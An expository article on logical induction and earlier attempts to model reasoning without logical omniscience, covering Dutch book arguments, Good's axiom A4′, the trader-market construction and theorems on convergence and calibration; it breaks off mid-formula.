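# Logical induction and earlier work on reasoning without logical omniscience

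## The problem: why probability theory requires knowing all of logic

Logical induction is a mathematical method for assigning probabilities to claims of logic and mathematics before anyone has proved or refuted them, and for revising those probabilities as proofs are found. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute introduced it in *Logical Induction* (2016). It continues an effort by statisticians, philosophers, logicians and economists, dating back to at least 1950, to describe good reasoning by people and machines that have not worked out everything that follows from their beliefs. The standard theories of probability, knowledge and choice do not describe such reasoners because they assume logical omniscience, which means that the reasoner is certain of every logical truth and sees every consequence of its beliefs.

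Yuan (2016) opens *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* by asking what the 10^100th digit of pi is, and supposes that the reader will give each possible digit a probability of about 1/10. This credence (a degree of belief, given as a number from 0 to 1) seems sensible, even though the definition of pi fixes the digit and nothing about it is random.

Garrabrant and colleagues distinguish logical uncertainty from the more familiar empirical kind with the example of a computer whose program you know but whose output you can't predict. If the input depends on a coin toss you didn't see, your uncertainty is empirical, and you have to look at the coin to resolve it. If the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, and you haven't done the calculation, your uncertainty is logical, and you can resolve it by thinking alone.

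### Sentences, proofs and programs

To assign probabilities to mathematical claims, we first need a fixed set of sentences. These are usually first-order sentences, which are statements in a formal language where "for every" and "there is" range over individual objects, such as numbers, and not over collections of them. A universal sentence is a claim about every object, like "For every n, the first n odd numbers add up to n²." We can check this claim for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and a single failure would refute it, but no finite number of successes would prove it.

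Proofs start from axioms. Peano arithmetic is the standard list of first-order axioms for the whole numbers, and it covers addition, multiplication and induction. Induction says that if a property holds for 0, and holds for the next number whenever it holds for a given number, then it holds for every whole number. The proof of the sentence about odd numbers uses induction.

A function is computable if some program can work out its value for every input in a finite time. One example is the function that takes n to the nth digit of pi. A program runs in polynomial time if its number of steps on input n stays below some fixed power of n, such as n³. Computer scientists use this as a rough standard for feasible calculation because polynomials grow much more slowly than exponentials. At n = 100, n³ is a million, while 2^n has 31 digits. But even a program that needed just n steps to find the nth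 digit of pi would be useless at n = 10^100.

By Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931, every consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list has some sentence of arithmetic that it neither proves nor refutes. Digits of pi don't have this problem, because a finite calculation settles each one, and a logician could rewrite that calculation as a proof in Peano arithmetic. Digits of pi are therefore a good test case, since someone who is unsure of one lacks only the calculation.

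### From the axioms to the digit

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Epistemology* gives the standard axioms for a probability function P, which come to this:

1. For any sentence A, P(A) lies between 0 and 1.
2. If A is a logical truth, P(A) = 1.
3. If A and B are logically incompatible, P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B).

Probabilism is the norm that credences must obey these axioms, and credences that obey them are coherent.

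If A implies B, a coherent reasoner is never more confident of A than of B. The implication makes A incompatible with not-B, so the third axiom gives P(A) + P(not-B) = P(A or not-B), which is at most 1 by the first axiom. Since "B or not-B" is a logical truth, P(B) + P(not-B) is exactly 1. Hence P(A) ≤ 1 − P(not-B) = P(B).

In small cases the axioms are sensible. For example, nobody should be more confident that a coin landed heads on its first two tosses than that it landed heads on the first. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, points out that probability theory was first used in philosophy for cases like this one, where a person can see all the logical relations at a glance. The problem is that "logical truth" and "incompatible", in the second and third axioms, refer to logical facts whether or not the reasoner has noticed them.

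Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. Garrabrant and colleagues argue that if φ is true, then 1+1=2 implies φ, so P(1+1=2) ≤ P(φ). In that case, a coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of φ as it is that 1+1=2.

The argument applies even though arithmetic is more than pure logic, because the calculation of the digit is a proof that uses finitely many axioms of Peano arithmetic. Those axioms can be joined into one long sentence C. If the digit is a 7, C implies φ by logic alone, so P(φ) ≥ P(C), and anyone certain of the axioms must be certain of φ. If it is some other digit, C implies not-φ, and their credence in φ must be 0. In neither case can it be 1/10. This is odd, because the ten candidates exclude one another and credences of 1/10 in each sum to 1. Those credences violate the probability axioms only through their connection with a calculation that the reasoner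 hasn't done.

More computing time would not solve the problem for the full language of arithmetic. Suppose a program could compute coherent credences for every arithmetical sentence, with credence 1 in each Peano axiom. One could then go through the sentences in order, adding each sentence or its negation to a list so that the credence in the whole list stays above 0. This is always possible, because the credences in the two possible extensions add up to the credence in the list so far. The finished list would be a consistent theory that contains Peano arithmetic and settles every sentence, and a program could write it out. By Gödel's theorem, no such theory exists, so no program can compute such credences.

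### The Dutch book argument

The best-known defence of the axioms comes from Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who connected credences with bets. In the philosopher Alan Hajek's version, a credence is the price at which a reasoner values a bet, whether buying or selling, so someone with credence 1/2 in heads would buy or sell a $1 bet on it (one that pays $1 if the coin lands heads) for 50 cents. A Dutch book is a combination of bets, all at the reasoner's own prices, that guarantees the reasoner an overall loss.

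The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives an example in which someone has credence 0.51 in a sentence S and 0.51 in not-S. A bookmaker sells this person a $1 bet on each for a total of $1.02. Exactly one of the bets pays, so the person loses two cents whether or not S is true. If both credences had been 0.49, the bookmaker would have bought the two bets from the person for 98 cents and collected the dollar. The person is safe from such a loss only if the two credences sum to 1. Similar bets guarantee a loss for anyone whose credences violate the other axioms. For example, someone with credence 0.9 in a logical truth will sell a $1 bet on it for 90 cents and then have to pay out the dollar.

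In the digit example, the bettor has credence 1/10 that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, and the bookmaker has calculated the digit. If it is a 7, the bookmaker buys a $1 bet on 7 for 10 cents, and the bettor loses 90 cents. If it is anything else, the bookmaker sells the same bet for 10 cents, and the bettor loses the 10 cents. Pi has the same digits in every logically possible world, so the bettor loses in all of them, which makes this a Dutch book by the definition.

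The bet on pi is still a strange case, because the bettor lost to someone who simply knew more. The person with two credences of 0.51 can find the mistake by adding them up, but the person betting on pi can find nothing wrong without a long calculation. A bookmaker who had already seen how a coin landed could win just as reliably, yet nobody would call the loser irrational, since the coin might have landed the other way. The usual set-up excludes the coin case by allowing the bookmaker no private knowledge of the world, but it allows any amount of private knowledge of arithmetic.

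The philosopher Ellery Eells complained that a bookmaker can run a Dutch book, in de Finetti's sense, just by knowing one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) adopt this complaint in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*. Their criterion keeps the bookmaker but restricts him, roughly, to betting strategies that a program can construct in polynomial time.

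Pettigrew locates the hidden premise in the choice of worlds. "Guaranteed" means "in every world that counts", and the argument yields the standard axioms only if no world counts except the logically possible ones. He would also admit impossible worlds, ways things might be for all the reasoner has worked out, though logic rules them out. One of his examples is a world in which the axioms of arithmetic hold and there are only finitely many primes. Once worlds with each of the ten digits in place 87,653 count, a bet on 7 at 10 cents wins in some and loses in others, and the guaranteed loss disappears. (The idea goes back to the philosopher Ian Hacking, who in 1967 tied rational betting to what the bettor is in a position to rule out.)

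The problem arises even for small calculations. In Pettigrew's other example, a first-year student who has just learned truth tables is given Peirce's law, (((p → q) → p) → p), as an exercise. Probabilism requires the student to be certain of the formula before filling in any of the table's four rows, but it is hard to see what the student has done wrong by waiting.

### Credence, knowledge and choice

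Logical omniscience takes a different form in each of the standard theories, and in probability theory it is certainty of logical truths. In *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, Eells identifies logical omniscience with the usual probability axioms. He thinks it very unrealistic to expect any scientist's degrees of belief to track all the logical facts those axioms cover.

In epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge, the assumption is closure, meaning that whoever knows some premises also knows everything that follows from them. Closure can be more demanding than probabilistic coherence because it treats knowledge as all-or-nothing. If a coherent reasoner has credence 0.99 in each of a hundred independent premises, their credence in a conclusion that depends on all of them may be as low as about 0.37 (0.99^100). But a reasoner who knows the hundred premises must, by closure, know the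 conclusion.

In decision theory, the assumption concerns acts. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 axioms remain the textbook account of rational choice, described an act as an assignment of a consequence to every state of the world. The agent knows these complete assignments when it compares acts. Suppose such an agent can keep one of ten free tickets, one for each possible value of the remote digit of pi, and a ticket pays $1 if its value is correct. The choice involves no gamble, because the agent already knows which ticket pays.

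*Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking 2012, a reprint of the 1967 essay) begins with Savage's own remark that a person who had to risk money on a remote digit of pi would have to compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. In the example of the ten tickets, an ordinary person who picks one blindly has a ticket worth 10 cents to him, and knowing the digit would let him pick the one worth a dollar. The calculation is therefore worth up to 90 cents to him, and if it costs $5 he should guess. Savage's theory can't give this advice, because its agent already knows the digit and gains nothing by calculating. Savage wondered whether the theory could account for the cost of thinking. He was inclined to believe that the attempt would lead to paradox, but he couldn't show it.

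De Finetti seems to have been less worried. In the preface to his 1974 treatise, quoted in Bayesian Spectacles' *PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST (Part III)*, he allows that we may be uncertain about something we could compute or deduce when we are unwilling or unable to make the effort. The bettor who is unsure of the digit of pi is in exactly this position, but de Finetti's own betting argument, read strictly, rules out such uncertainty.

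"Uncertainty" may also be the wrong word for these failures. In *Logical omniscience*, Schwarz describes a chess player who makes a move that lets the opponent force mate in two. The player knew how every piece moves and could have followed each step of an explanation, but he hadn't put the steps together. Schwarz calls this a problem of access rather than ignorance. He doubts that impossible worlds help, since it is unclear what sort of world the player would have had in mind. This is persuasive for the chess player, but it settles less in the case of the remote digit of pi. Someone who knows how to calculate pi arguably already has the information in some form, but they still have to name a price for the bet, and calling the problem one of access doesn't determine what that price should be.

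### Good's repair

The British statistician I. J. Good stated the problem clearly well before Savage, in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950). The book builds probability on six axioms and a proposition H\*, which stands for "all the usual basic assumptions of logic and pure mathematics". Whatever H\* implies counts as certain, and Good derives as a theorem that a claim is never more probable than its consequences. In a short section on mathematical theorems, he considers the proposition that the millionth digit of pi is a 7. Its probability has to be 1 or 0. But he writes that nobody has done the calculation, and that it is natural, at least for betting purposes, to say the probability is about 1/10. He has to reject that judgment under his theory, "in common with most other theories".

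Good notes that applied mathematicians and chess players save time by relying on theorems that they only think are very likely. People who calculate the limit of a sequence often stop once three successive terms are close together, though they have no proof that the next terms will stay close.

Good's remedy is to replace axiom A4, which gives logically equivalent propositions the same probability, with A4′, which applies only "if you have seen that E and F are equivalent". A theorem then becomes certain only when it is proved. A set of judgments found to lead to a contradiction is "now unreasonable", whereas under A4 it would have been unreasonable all along. Good thought the rest of his theory would work in much the same way, though he only sketched how.

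Under A4′, a reasoner may assign probability 1/10 to the millionth digit being a 7, but may also assign 0.99 without any calculation or reason, until a proof settles the digit. Garrabrant and colleagues raise this objection against all proposals that suspend the rule P(A) ≤ P(B) until the reasoner has proved that A implies B. These proposals leave open which probabilities to assign before the proof, and mathematicians spend most of their working lives without the proofs they are looking for. In 2014 Yitang Zhang published a proof that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within a fixed distance of each other. This was surely some evidence for the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs differ by exactly 2. Garrabrant and colleagues ask how much evidence it was, and a rule that applies only after a proof is found does not determine this.

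## How logical induction works: a market in sentences

Good's repair left a reasoner free to hold any credence about a digit of pi until someone proved what the digit was. Logical induction also leaves each credence on any single day unrestricted, but it restricts how credences behave over an endless series of days. It requires that nobody with limited computing power can make ever more money by betting against them. Garrabrant and colleagues model this as a stock market in which the stocks are sentences. A share of a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. As in the Dutch book argument, the reasoner's credence in a sentence is the price at which it has to buy or sell shares.

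### Prices, theorems and traders

A price list gives every sentence of a formal language a price, which must be a fraction from 0 to 1 that a program can compute. A market is a computable sequence of price lists, one for each day. If P_n(φ) = 0.75, the reasoner has credence 0.75 in φ on day n. Garrabrant and colleagues picture a large spreadsheet with a row for each sentence and a column for each day, which the reasoner fills in column by column. Only the entries in the spreadsheet count as beliefs, not what the reasoner could still work out from them.

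Theorems come from a deductive process, a computable procedure that outputs a growing finite list of theorems day by day. In the standard example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. The theorems could also come from a public database to which mathematicians add computer-checked proofs.

A trader is a rule that produces an order each day. For each of finitely many sentences, the order gives a formula that turns the prices so far, including today's, into a number of shares to buy. A negative number means selling. The formulas can use prices, rational numbers, addition, multiplication, the larger of two quantities, and a form of division that never divides by zero. These operations are continuous, so a tiny change in the prices makes only a tiny change in the order.

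One of the paper's traders compares the price of φ with the price of "not not φ". It buys shares of the cheaper sentence and sells shares of the more expensive one, and the number of shares equals the difference between the two prices. This trader can correct the market without any information about whether φ is true, or even what φ is about.

A trader is efficiently computable if a program can write out its order for day n in time polynomial in n. This limit applies only to the traders. In the construction below, the program that sets the prices takes much longer.

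### Plausible worlds and exploitation

To tell whether a trader is ahead, we have to value shares of sentences that nobody has proved or refuted. Garrabrant and colleagues do this using worlds. A world is any assignment of "true" or "false" to all the sentences. It is plausible on day n if it respects propositional logic (the rules for "and", "or" and "not") and assigns "true" to every theorem listed by day n.

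This is a weak requirement, because propositional logic treats a sentence that begins with "for every" or "there is" as a single unit and ignores its contents. In the early days there are plausible worlds where the 10^100th digit of pi is both 7 and 3, and others where it is none of the ten digits. These worlds remain plausible until the relevant theorems reach the list. The advantage is that a program can check whether a finite set of truth values fits a finite list of theorems, while no program can check in general whether a set of sentences is consistent with Peano arithmetic.

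In any given world, the value of a trader's holdings is its cash, plus $1 for each share it owns of a true sentence, minus $1 for each share it has sold of a true sentence. Now consider the set of all such values, for every day n and every world that is plausible on day n:

{ value in W of all trades up to day n : n ≥ 1, W plausible on day n }

The trader exploits the market if this set is bounded below and unbounded above, meaning that the trader's possible losses are limited but its possible gains are not. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

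Suppose a market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the theorem appears on the list, the sentence is false in some plausible worlds, where the trader has lost everything it spent. If the theorem appears on day t, the trader has never risked more than 50 cents times t. From then on each share is certain to be worth $1, so the trader gains 50 cents a day forever and exploits the market.

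If the market dropped the worlds and paid out when a proof appeared, it would only predict whether a sentence will be proved, as Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) point out in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*. A sentence and its negation should then both be worth nothing if neither has a proof, although one of them must be true. Valuing shares by plausible worlds avoids this. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, "φ or ψ" is provable but neither φ nor ψ is. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once "φ or ψ" is on the list, at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the holdings are worth at least $10.

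A trader can exploit the market without the guaranteed profit that a Dutch book provides. If nobody ever refutes a sentence and its price falls towards zero, a trader can buy one share below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents and so on, and never spend more than $1 in total. On every day there is a plausible world where the sentence is true and all these shares pay out, so the possible gain has no limit, which counts as exploitation. The criterion therefore rules out more than Dutch books. In other respects it is much weaker, because it allows any limited loss and any loss to a bookmaker who needs too much computing time. Yuan calls it a weak "no Dutch book" condition for this reason.

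A similar idea in economics is the efficient market hypothesis, under which prices already reflect the available information, so no one can expect to keep beating the market. *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* (2025) describes the result about logical inductors as a precise version of that hypothesis. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, summarises the criterion as requiring that no polynomial-time trader with bounded risk can make unbounded profit.

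### Two sentences that cannot both be true

Let A and B be mutually exclusive sentences, for example "the 10^100th digit of pi is a 7" and "the 10^100th digit of pi is a 3". Suppose the market prices A at 0.70 and B at 0.60. A trader sells one share of each and takes in $1.30. Its result depends on the world:

| A | B | Trader pays out | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | $0 | +$1.30 |
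| true | false | $1 | +$0.30 |
| false | true | $1 | +$0.30 |
| true | true | $2 | −$0.70 |

A mathematician can see at once that the last row is impossible, but a world with both sentences true still counts as plausible until the theorem "not both A and B" appears on the list. Until then, the trader's worst case is a loss of 70 cents. Once the theorem appears, the last row is ruled out and the trader has gained at least 30 cents.

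Now suppose that the prices stay the same, the trader sells one share of each sentence every day, and the theorem appears on day 10. After nine days, the trader could lose at most $6.30. On day 10, the ten pairs it has sold give it a profit of at least $3.00 in every plausible world, and this minimum rises by 30 cents a day from then on. The trader's losses never exceed $6.30 and its gains have no limit, so it exploits the market.

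However, the market could quote these prices for a thousand days, lose at least $300 to this trader, then correct the prices and still be a logical inductor, because the criterion prohibits only unlimited losses. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that changing a market's prices on finitely many days never affects whether it is a logical inductor. If we set every price to 0 on day 23, including the price of "1+1=2", the market would still qualify. We therefore can't use the criterion to judge whether any particular day's prices are reasonable. Like Good's theory, it permits a credence of 0.99 today in a claim about the 10^100th digit of pi.

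The criterion constrains prices more when new questions arrive every day. Suppose that each day brings a new pair of mutually exclusive sentences, and that the proofs of "not both" take longer and longer to appear. A trader can sell one overpriced pair, wait for its theorem, and collect at least 30 cents before selling another. Because it has only one unsettled pair at a time, it never risks more than 70 cents. If overpriced pairs keep turning up, its profits grow without limit, however slow the proofs are. A logical inductor must therefore eventually stop overpricing new pairs on the day they appear, which may be long before anyone proves that the sentences exclude each other. Similarly, a trader that bets on one remote digit of pi after another forces credences towards 1/10, provided that no efficient method predicts the digits better.

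### Setting prices against one trader

To show that a market can meet the criterion, Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that produces a logical inductor for any deductive process. Before the algorithm sets the day's prices, each trader must submit a formula that determines its order from those prices. The algorithm can then look for prices at which the formula gives an order that gains almost nothing.

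This is easy with one sentence and one trader. Suppose the trader orders 0.6 − p shares at a price of p dollars. It buys 0.2 of a share at 40 cents and sells 0.3 of a share at 90 cents. At 60 cents it orders nothing, so the algorithm sets that price and the trader can't gain in any world. For a trader that instead buys at every price, the algorithm sets the price at $1, because no one can profit by paying $1 for something worth at most $1. For a trader that sells at every price, it sets the price at $0.

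This method depends on traders' orders changing continuously with price. For example, a trader might buy one share whenever the price is below 60 cents and otherwise sell one. Its order jumps from +1 to −1 without passing through zero, and at every price it gains at least 40 cents in some world.

The jump from buying to selling causes the most trouble with sentences about the market itself. The market is computable, so the language of arithmetic can describe its prices, and a construction like Gödel's produces a sentence χ equivalent to "the price of χ today is below 50 cents". If the price is below 50 cents, χ is true, and a buyer makes more than 50 cents a share. If the price is 50 cents or more, χ is false, and a seller makes at least 50 cents a share. A trader that could switch from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents would profit at any price.

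A continuous trader has to make the change gradually. It might buy one share at 49 cents or less, sell one at 51 cents or more, and scale its order smoothly in between. At 50 cents it orders nothing, so the algorithm can choose that price. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret continuity as a limit on precision, since traders can use the prices but can't react sharply to arbitrarily small differences in them. The restriction makes little difference to a trader in ordinary cases. For example, the trader in A and B can sell a full share of each when the two prices add up to 1.20 or more, nothing when they add up to 1.10 or less, and part of a share of each in between.

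When an order covers several sentences, the algorithm can't set the prices one at a time, because the order for A may depend on the price of B. The solution uses Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. If a continuous rule moves each point of a square, a cube or a higher-dimensional cube to some point of the same shape, then by this theorem at least one point stays where it is. A list of k prices between 0 and 1 is a point in a k-dimensional cube. The rule that Garrabrant and colleagues apply to it is

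new price of φ = old price of φ + number of shares of φ ordered at the old prices,

with anything above 1 reduced to 1 and anything below 0 raised to 0. It is odd to add a price to a number of shares, as they admit, but the rule is continuous and so has a fixed point. At the fixed point, if the trader is buying φ, the price of φ must be 1, since otherwise the rule would raise it. If the trader is selling φ, the price must be 0. The trader can therefore buy only at $1 and sell only for nothing, and it can't gain in any world. In the one-sentence example, the rule takes p to p + (0.6 − p), which is 0.6 whatever p was.

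Brouwer's theorem guarantees that such prices exist, but it doesn't show how to find them, and they may not be fractions. The algorithm therefore goes through all the possible lists of fractional prices. For each list, it works out the trader's order and checks every combination of truth values for the sentences involved. It stops at the first list that limits the trader's gain on day n to 1/2^n dollars. By continuity, prices close enough to the fixed point will pass this test, so the search always ends. The trader's total gain is then at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1, so the trader doesn't exploit the market.

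A single trader usually leaves many possible prices. The trader described above will be stopped by any prices for A and B that add up to 1.10 or less, such as 0.55 and 0.55, or 0.90 and 0.10. To get good prices, the algorithm needs many traders, each of which may detect only one kind of mistake.

### Combining all the traders into one

The criterion covers every efficiently computable trader, and there are infinitely many. Garrabrant and colleagues combine them into one trader, which they call the trading firm, and set prices so that it can't exploit the market.

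The construction starts with a list of the traders. No program can decide in general whether another program runs in polynomial time, so the list pairs every program with every polynomial. On day n, the algorithm runs each program for the number of steps its polynomial allows. If the program produces a valid order in that time, the order stands. Otherwise, that trader does nothing that day. Every efficiently computable trader appears on this list. The firm takes on the first trader on day 1, the second on day 2, and so on.

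The algorithm gives each trader a budget, because if it simply added up all the orders, one trader's losses could cancel another's gains. The firm might then break even while the successful trader was exploiting the market. If an order could take a trader's losses past its budget in some plausible world, the algorithm scales the order down until it can't. Once the trader's original orders would have used up the whole budget, the algorithm permanently stops it from trading.

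The trader that sells a share of A at 0.70 and a share of B at 0.60 every day, with the theorem due on day 10, has a possible loss of $1.40 after two days. If its budget is $2, it has 60 cents left. Its third order could lose 70 cents, so the algorithm cuts that order to six-sevenths of its size. That uses up the budget, so the trader is out of the market from day 4 and misses all the later profits. With a budget of $7 it trades freely, since its possible loss never goes above $6.30. The budget a good trader will need can't be known in advance, so the firm includes a copy of each trader with a budget of $1, another with $2, another with $3, and so on.

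Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh restate the algorithm, but they cancel an order that breaks the budget instead of scaling it down. This change may matter, although they write that it makes no difference. The fixed-point argument needs orders to be continuous in the prices, and an order that vanishes when the prices cross a certain line is no longer continuous.

The firm multiplies the orders of trader number k with budget b by 1/2^(k+b). These weights limit the firm's total losses to $2, the sum of b/2^(k+b) over all k and b, even if every trader loses its whole budget at every budget level. The firm's combined order is a sum of infinitely many terms, but the algorithm can calculate it in finite time each day because only n traders are active on day n, and beyond a certain size the budgets no longer affect their orders.

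On day n, the full algorithm works out the firm's order as a formula, then searches for prices at which that order can gain at most 1/2^n dollars. In a comment on Yuan's post, Oscar Cunningham calls the firm a "super-bookie" and notes that it is computable but not efficiently computable.

If the firm can't exploit the market, neither can any trader in it. Suppose some trader could. Some budget would be large enough never to restrict that trader. The firm holds a fixed fraction of the trader's position at that budget, and its other positions together lose at most $2. A fixed fraction of an unlimited gain is still unlimited, so the firm would exploit the market too. But the algorithm keeps the firm's total gain to at most $1, so no such trader exists.

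The same figures limit how long a mistake can last. If the trader in A and B is first on the list and has a budget of $7, its weight is 1/2^8, or 1/256. If its gains reach V dollars, the firm gains at least V/256 − 2, and since this can't exceed 1, V is at most $768. The trader gains 30 cents a day, so the market can't keep quoting 0.70 and 0.60 for more than 2,560 days. If the trader is thousandth on the list, the limit in days has more than 300 digits. The market may well correct itself sooner, for instance because of another trader, but the construction doesn't guarantee it.

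The search for prices checks all combinations of truth values, plausible or not, so the theorems affect prices only indirectly, through the budgets and through traders that consult the list. Suppose one trader always buys "1+1=2" and another always sells it. Once the theorem is on the list, the seller loses in every plausible world and uses up one budget after another, while the buyer no longer risks anything. The buying orders eventually outweigh the selling orders, and the firm can then make a worthwhile profit unless the price is close to $1.

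### Running time

Garrabrant and colleagues don't intend the algorithm for practical use and describe its running time as "abysmal". They give no exact figure, because the time depends on the order in which the algorithm lists the traders and the fractions. Even if the firm's order involves only 20 sentences and the algorithm tries prices in steps of one cent, there are about 10^40 price lists to consider. For each one, the algorithm may have to check about a million combinations of truth values. The number of sentences grows as new traders join, and the price steps must get finer because the permitted gain halves every day.

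Garrabrant and colleagues note in their 2017 paper that polynomial time is "not crucial to the definition". The construction needs only a list of traders that a program can generate, so one could use traders limited to linear time, whose number of steps grows in proportion to n. A market built for these weaker traders could run faster, but its prices would have to reflect fewer patterns.

Another limit applies to every logical inductor over a theory that can describe computations, such as Peano arithmetic, and faster computers would not remove it. The price of a provable sentence always approaches 1, but no program can calculate in advance how long this will take. Suppose a program could take any sentence and a margin, such as 0.01, and give a day after which the price would stay within that margin of 1 if the sentence was provable. One could then decide whether any sentence was provable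 by running two searches side by side. One search would look for a proof. The other would look for a margin and a day, later than the one the program gave, on which the price was still too low. If the sentence has a proof, only the first search succeeds. If it has no proof, its price settles below 1, so only the second succeeds. But no method can decide provability for all sentences of arithmetic, so the program can't exist, and there is no general way to tell when the price of an unproved conjecture has become reliable.

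## What has been proved about logical inductors, and what has not

The logical induction criterion is only about traders and their gains, but Garrabrant and colleagues derive nearly fifty theorems from it, on subjects including truth, frequencies and self-knowledge. Most of the proofs argue that if a market lacked the property in question, some efficiently computable trader could profit from this forever, so every logical inductor must have the property. The theorems therefore hold for every logical inductor over a consistent theory, however its prices are computed.

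### Where prices settle

The price of every sentence converges, meaning that the limit P_∞(φ) = lim P_n(φ) exists for each φ. If the price of some sentence kept dipping below 40 cents and climbing above 60, a trader programmed with those two numbers could buy below 40, sell above 60 and make at least 20 cents a share each cycle without forecasting the swings. It would have to limit its holdings. A trader that bought 10 shares in the first dip, 100 in the second and 1,000 in the third would risk more each time, and its possible losses would have no limit. The trader in the proof never holds more than one share.

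The limiting prices are also coherent. Theorems get 1, refutable sentences get 0, and if the theory proves that φ and ψ exclude each other, then P_∞(φ or ψ) = P_∞(φ) + P_∞(ψ). If the two sides differed, a trader could wait until "not both" was proved and the three prices had settled, then buy the cheaper side and sell the more expensive one. The payoffs cancel in every plausible world, so the trader keeps the difference and can repeat the trade every day. An algorithm that Abram Demski published in 2012 is also coherent in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues think the main appeal of their method is how early its credences become reasonable.

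If the theory doesn't refute φ, then P_∞(φ) > 0, and if it doesn't prove φ, then P_∞(φ) < 1. They call this non-dogmatism. The trader that enforces the first half is the one from the last section that buys a share below 50 cents, another below 25, and so on. A sharper version gives a minimum:

P_∞(φ) ≥ C · 2^(−κ(φ))

Here κ(φ) is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs φ, and C is a positive constant that doesn't depend on φ. The guaranteed minimum probability is therefore higher for simple sentences than for complicated ones. In the limit, a logical inductor also gives a positive probability to every consistent infinite list of axioms that a program can generate, such as the axioms of standard set theory. Independent credences of 1/2 in each axiom would give the whole list a probability of 0.

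Non-dogmatism prevents a logical inductor from becoming certain that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic, if consistent, can't prove its own consistency, so the inductor's credence in that consistency converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1. Yet for any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor's credence on day n that no proof of a contradiction has f(n) or fewer symbols tends to 1 as n increases.

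### Learning ahead of proof

A reasoner could get every theorem right eventually by waiting for the proofs. Logical inductors do better when theorems arrive in a sequence φ_1, φ_2, φ_3 and so on, and a program can write down the nth one in time polynomial in n. For every such sequence,

P_n(φ_n) → 1,

even if the proof of φ_n appears long after day n. Consider a slow program that outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, though the theory can't prove this in general. Let φ_n be the claim that it does so on input n. Running the program proves each φ_n, but that may take far more than n days. If theorems kept turning up at less than 90 cents on day n, a trader could buy one share at a time and wait for each proof, like the seller of overpriced pairs in the last section, and gain at least 10 cents a time. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the market to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checks enough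 of Ramanujan's unproved formulas to start trusting the next ones.

The choice of the nth sentence on the nth day is arbitrary. The even-numbered theorems and the odd-numbered theorems each form an efficiently computable sequence too, so the inductor eventually learns at least two new theorems a day, and the same reasoning gives n² theorems by day n. The inductor also learns relationships between sentences. For example, if exactly three of each day's seven new sentences are true, their prices will eventually add up to about 3, even if nobody can tell which three are true.

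The digits of pi may have no pattern to learn except a frequency. Garrabrant and colleagues say in their abstract that a logical inductor gives about 10% to "the nth digit of pi is a 7" for large n, if late digits are hard to predict. The nth digit doesn't meet that condition, because a program can calculate it in time polynomial in n. A trader can therefore calculate the digit by day n, and the market has to learn it. Their formal example instead uses digit number Ack(n, n), where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that Ack(4, 4) is far larger than 10^100. The sentence about that digit is still short, because it only has to name the function.

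"Logical Induction" calls a sequence of decidable sentences pseudorandom with frequency p if the proportion of true sentences tends to p in the whole sequence and in every infinite subsequence that an efficient rule picks out, including rules that use the market's prices. (Strictly, the rules assign weights, which vary continuously with the prices.) For such a sequence, P_n(φ_n) → p. Suppose p is 10% and the price kept falling below 8 cents. A trader could buy on those days. An efficient rule picks these days, so a tenth of the trader's shares pay out in the long run and it gains at least 2 cents a share on average. The trader has to cap the number of unsettled bets it holds, but its losses from early bad luck are finite.

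The rules are allowed to use prices because the market's algorithm runs for much longer than any trader, so its prices could contain information about digits that the traders can't calculate. The market shouldn't be able to calculate the Ackermann digits either. The example assumes, without proof, that these digits are pseudorandom.

Logical inductors are calibrated on decidable sentences. If the proportion of true sentences converges over the days on which P_n(φ_n) is about 80%, it converges to about 80%. If it converged to 70%, a trader could sell a share on each of those days for an average gain of 10 cents per share.

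The proportion may never settle, though. Garrabrant and colleagues construct a sequence from groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 sentences and so on. The sentences in each group are all true if a remote digit of pi chosen for that group is even, and all false if it is odd. Each completed group makes up about 90% of the sentences so far, so the overall proportion of truths swings between above 90% and below 10%. A reasoner who sensibly gives every sentence 50% therefore looks badly calibrated most of the time. For sequences like this, the calibration theorem guarantees only that the proportion keeps coming back close to the stated credence. A stronger theorem on pseudorandomness shows that the inductor does learn to assign 50% here if the digits are unpredictable.

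### Credences about its own credences

A sentence of arithmetic can describe the market's prices, for example "today's price of φ_n is between 0.6 and 0.8". If today's price of φ_n is 0.7, a trader can see that the sentence is true, buy it while its own price is low, and wait for someone to prove it by rerunning the market's algorithm. The prices of true sentences of this kind therefore tend to 1 and the prices of false ones tend to 0, except when the price described is very close to an endpoint of the stated range.

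The exception allows for paradoxical sentences like the one in the last section. Let χ_n be equivalent to "the price of χ_n on day n is below 80 cents". Buyers would profit if the price kept falling clearly below 80 cents, and sellers would profit if it kept rising clearly above. So P_n(χ_n) → 0.8, and the price gets so close to 80 cents that no efficient trader can profit by guessing which side it is on.

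A logical inductor also expects no predictable change in its credences. If f(n) is a later day that a program can work out quickly enough, then

P_n(φ_n) − E_n(P_f(n)(φ_n)) → 0,

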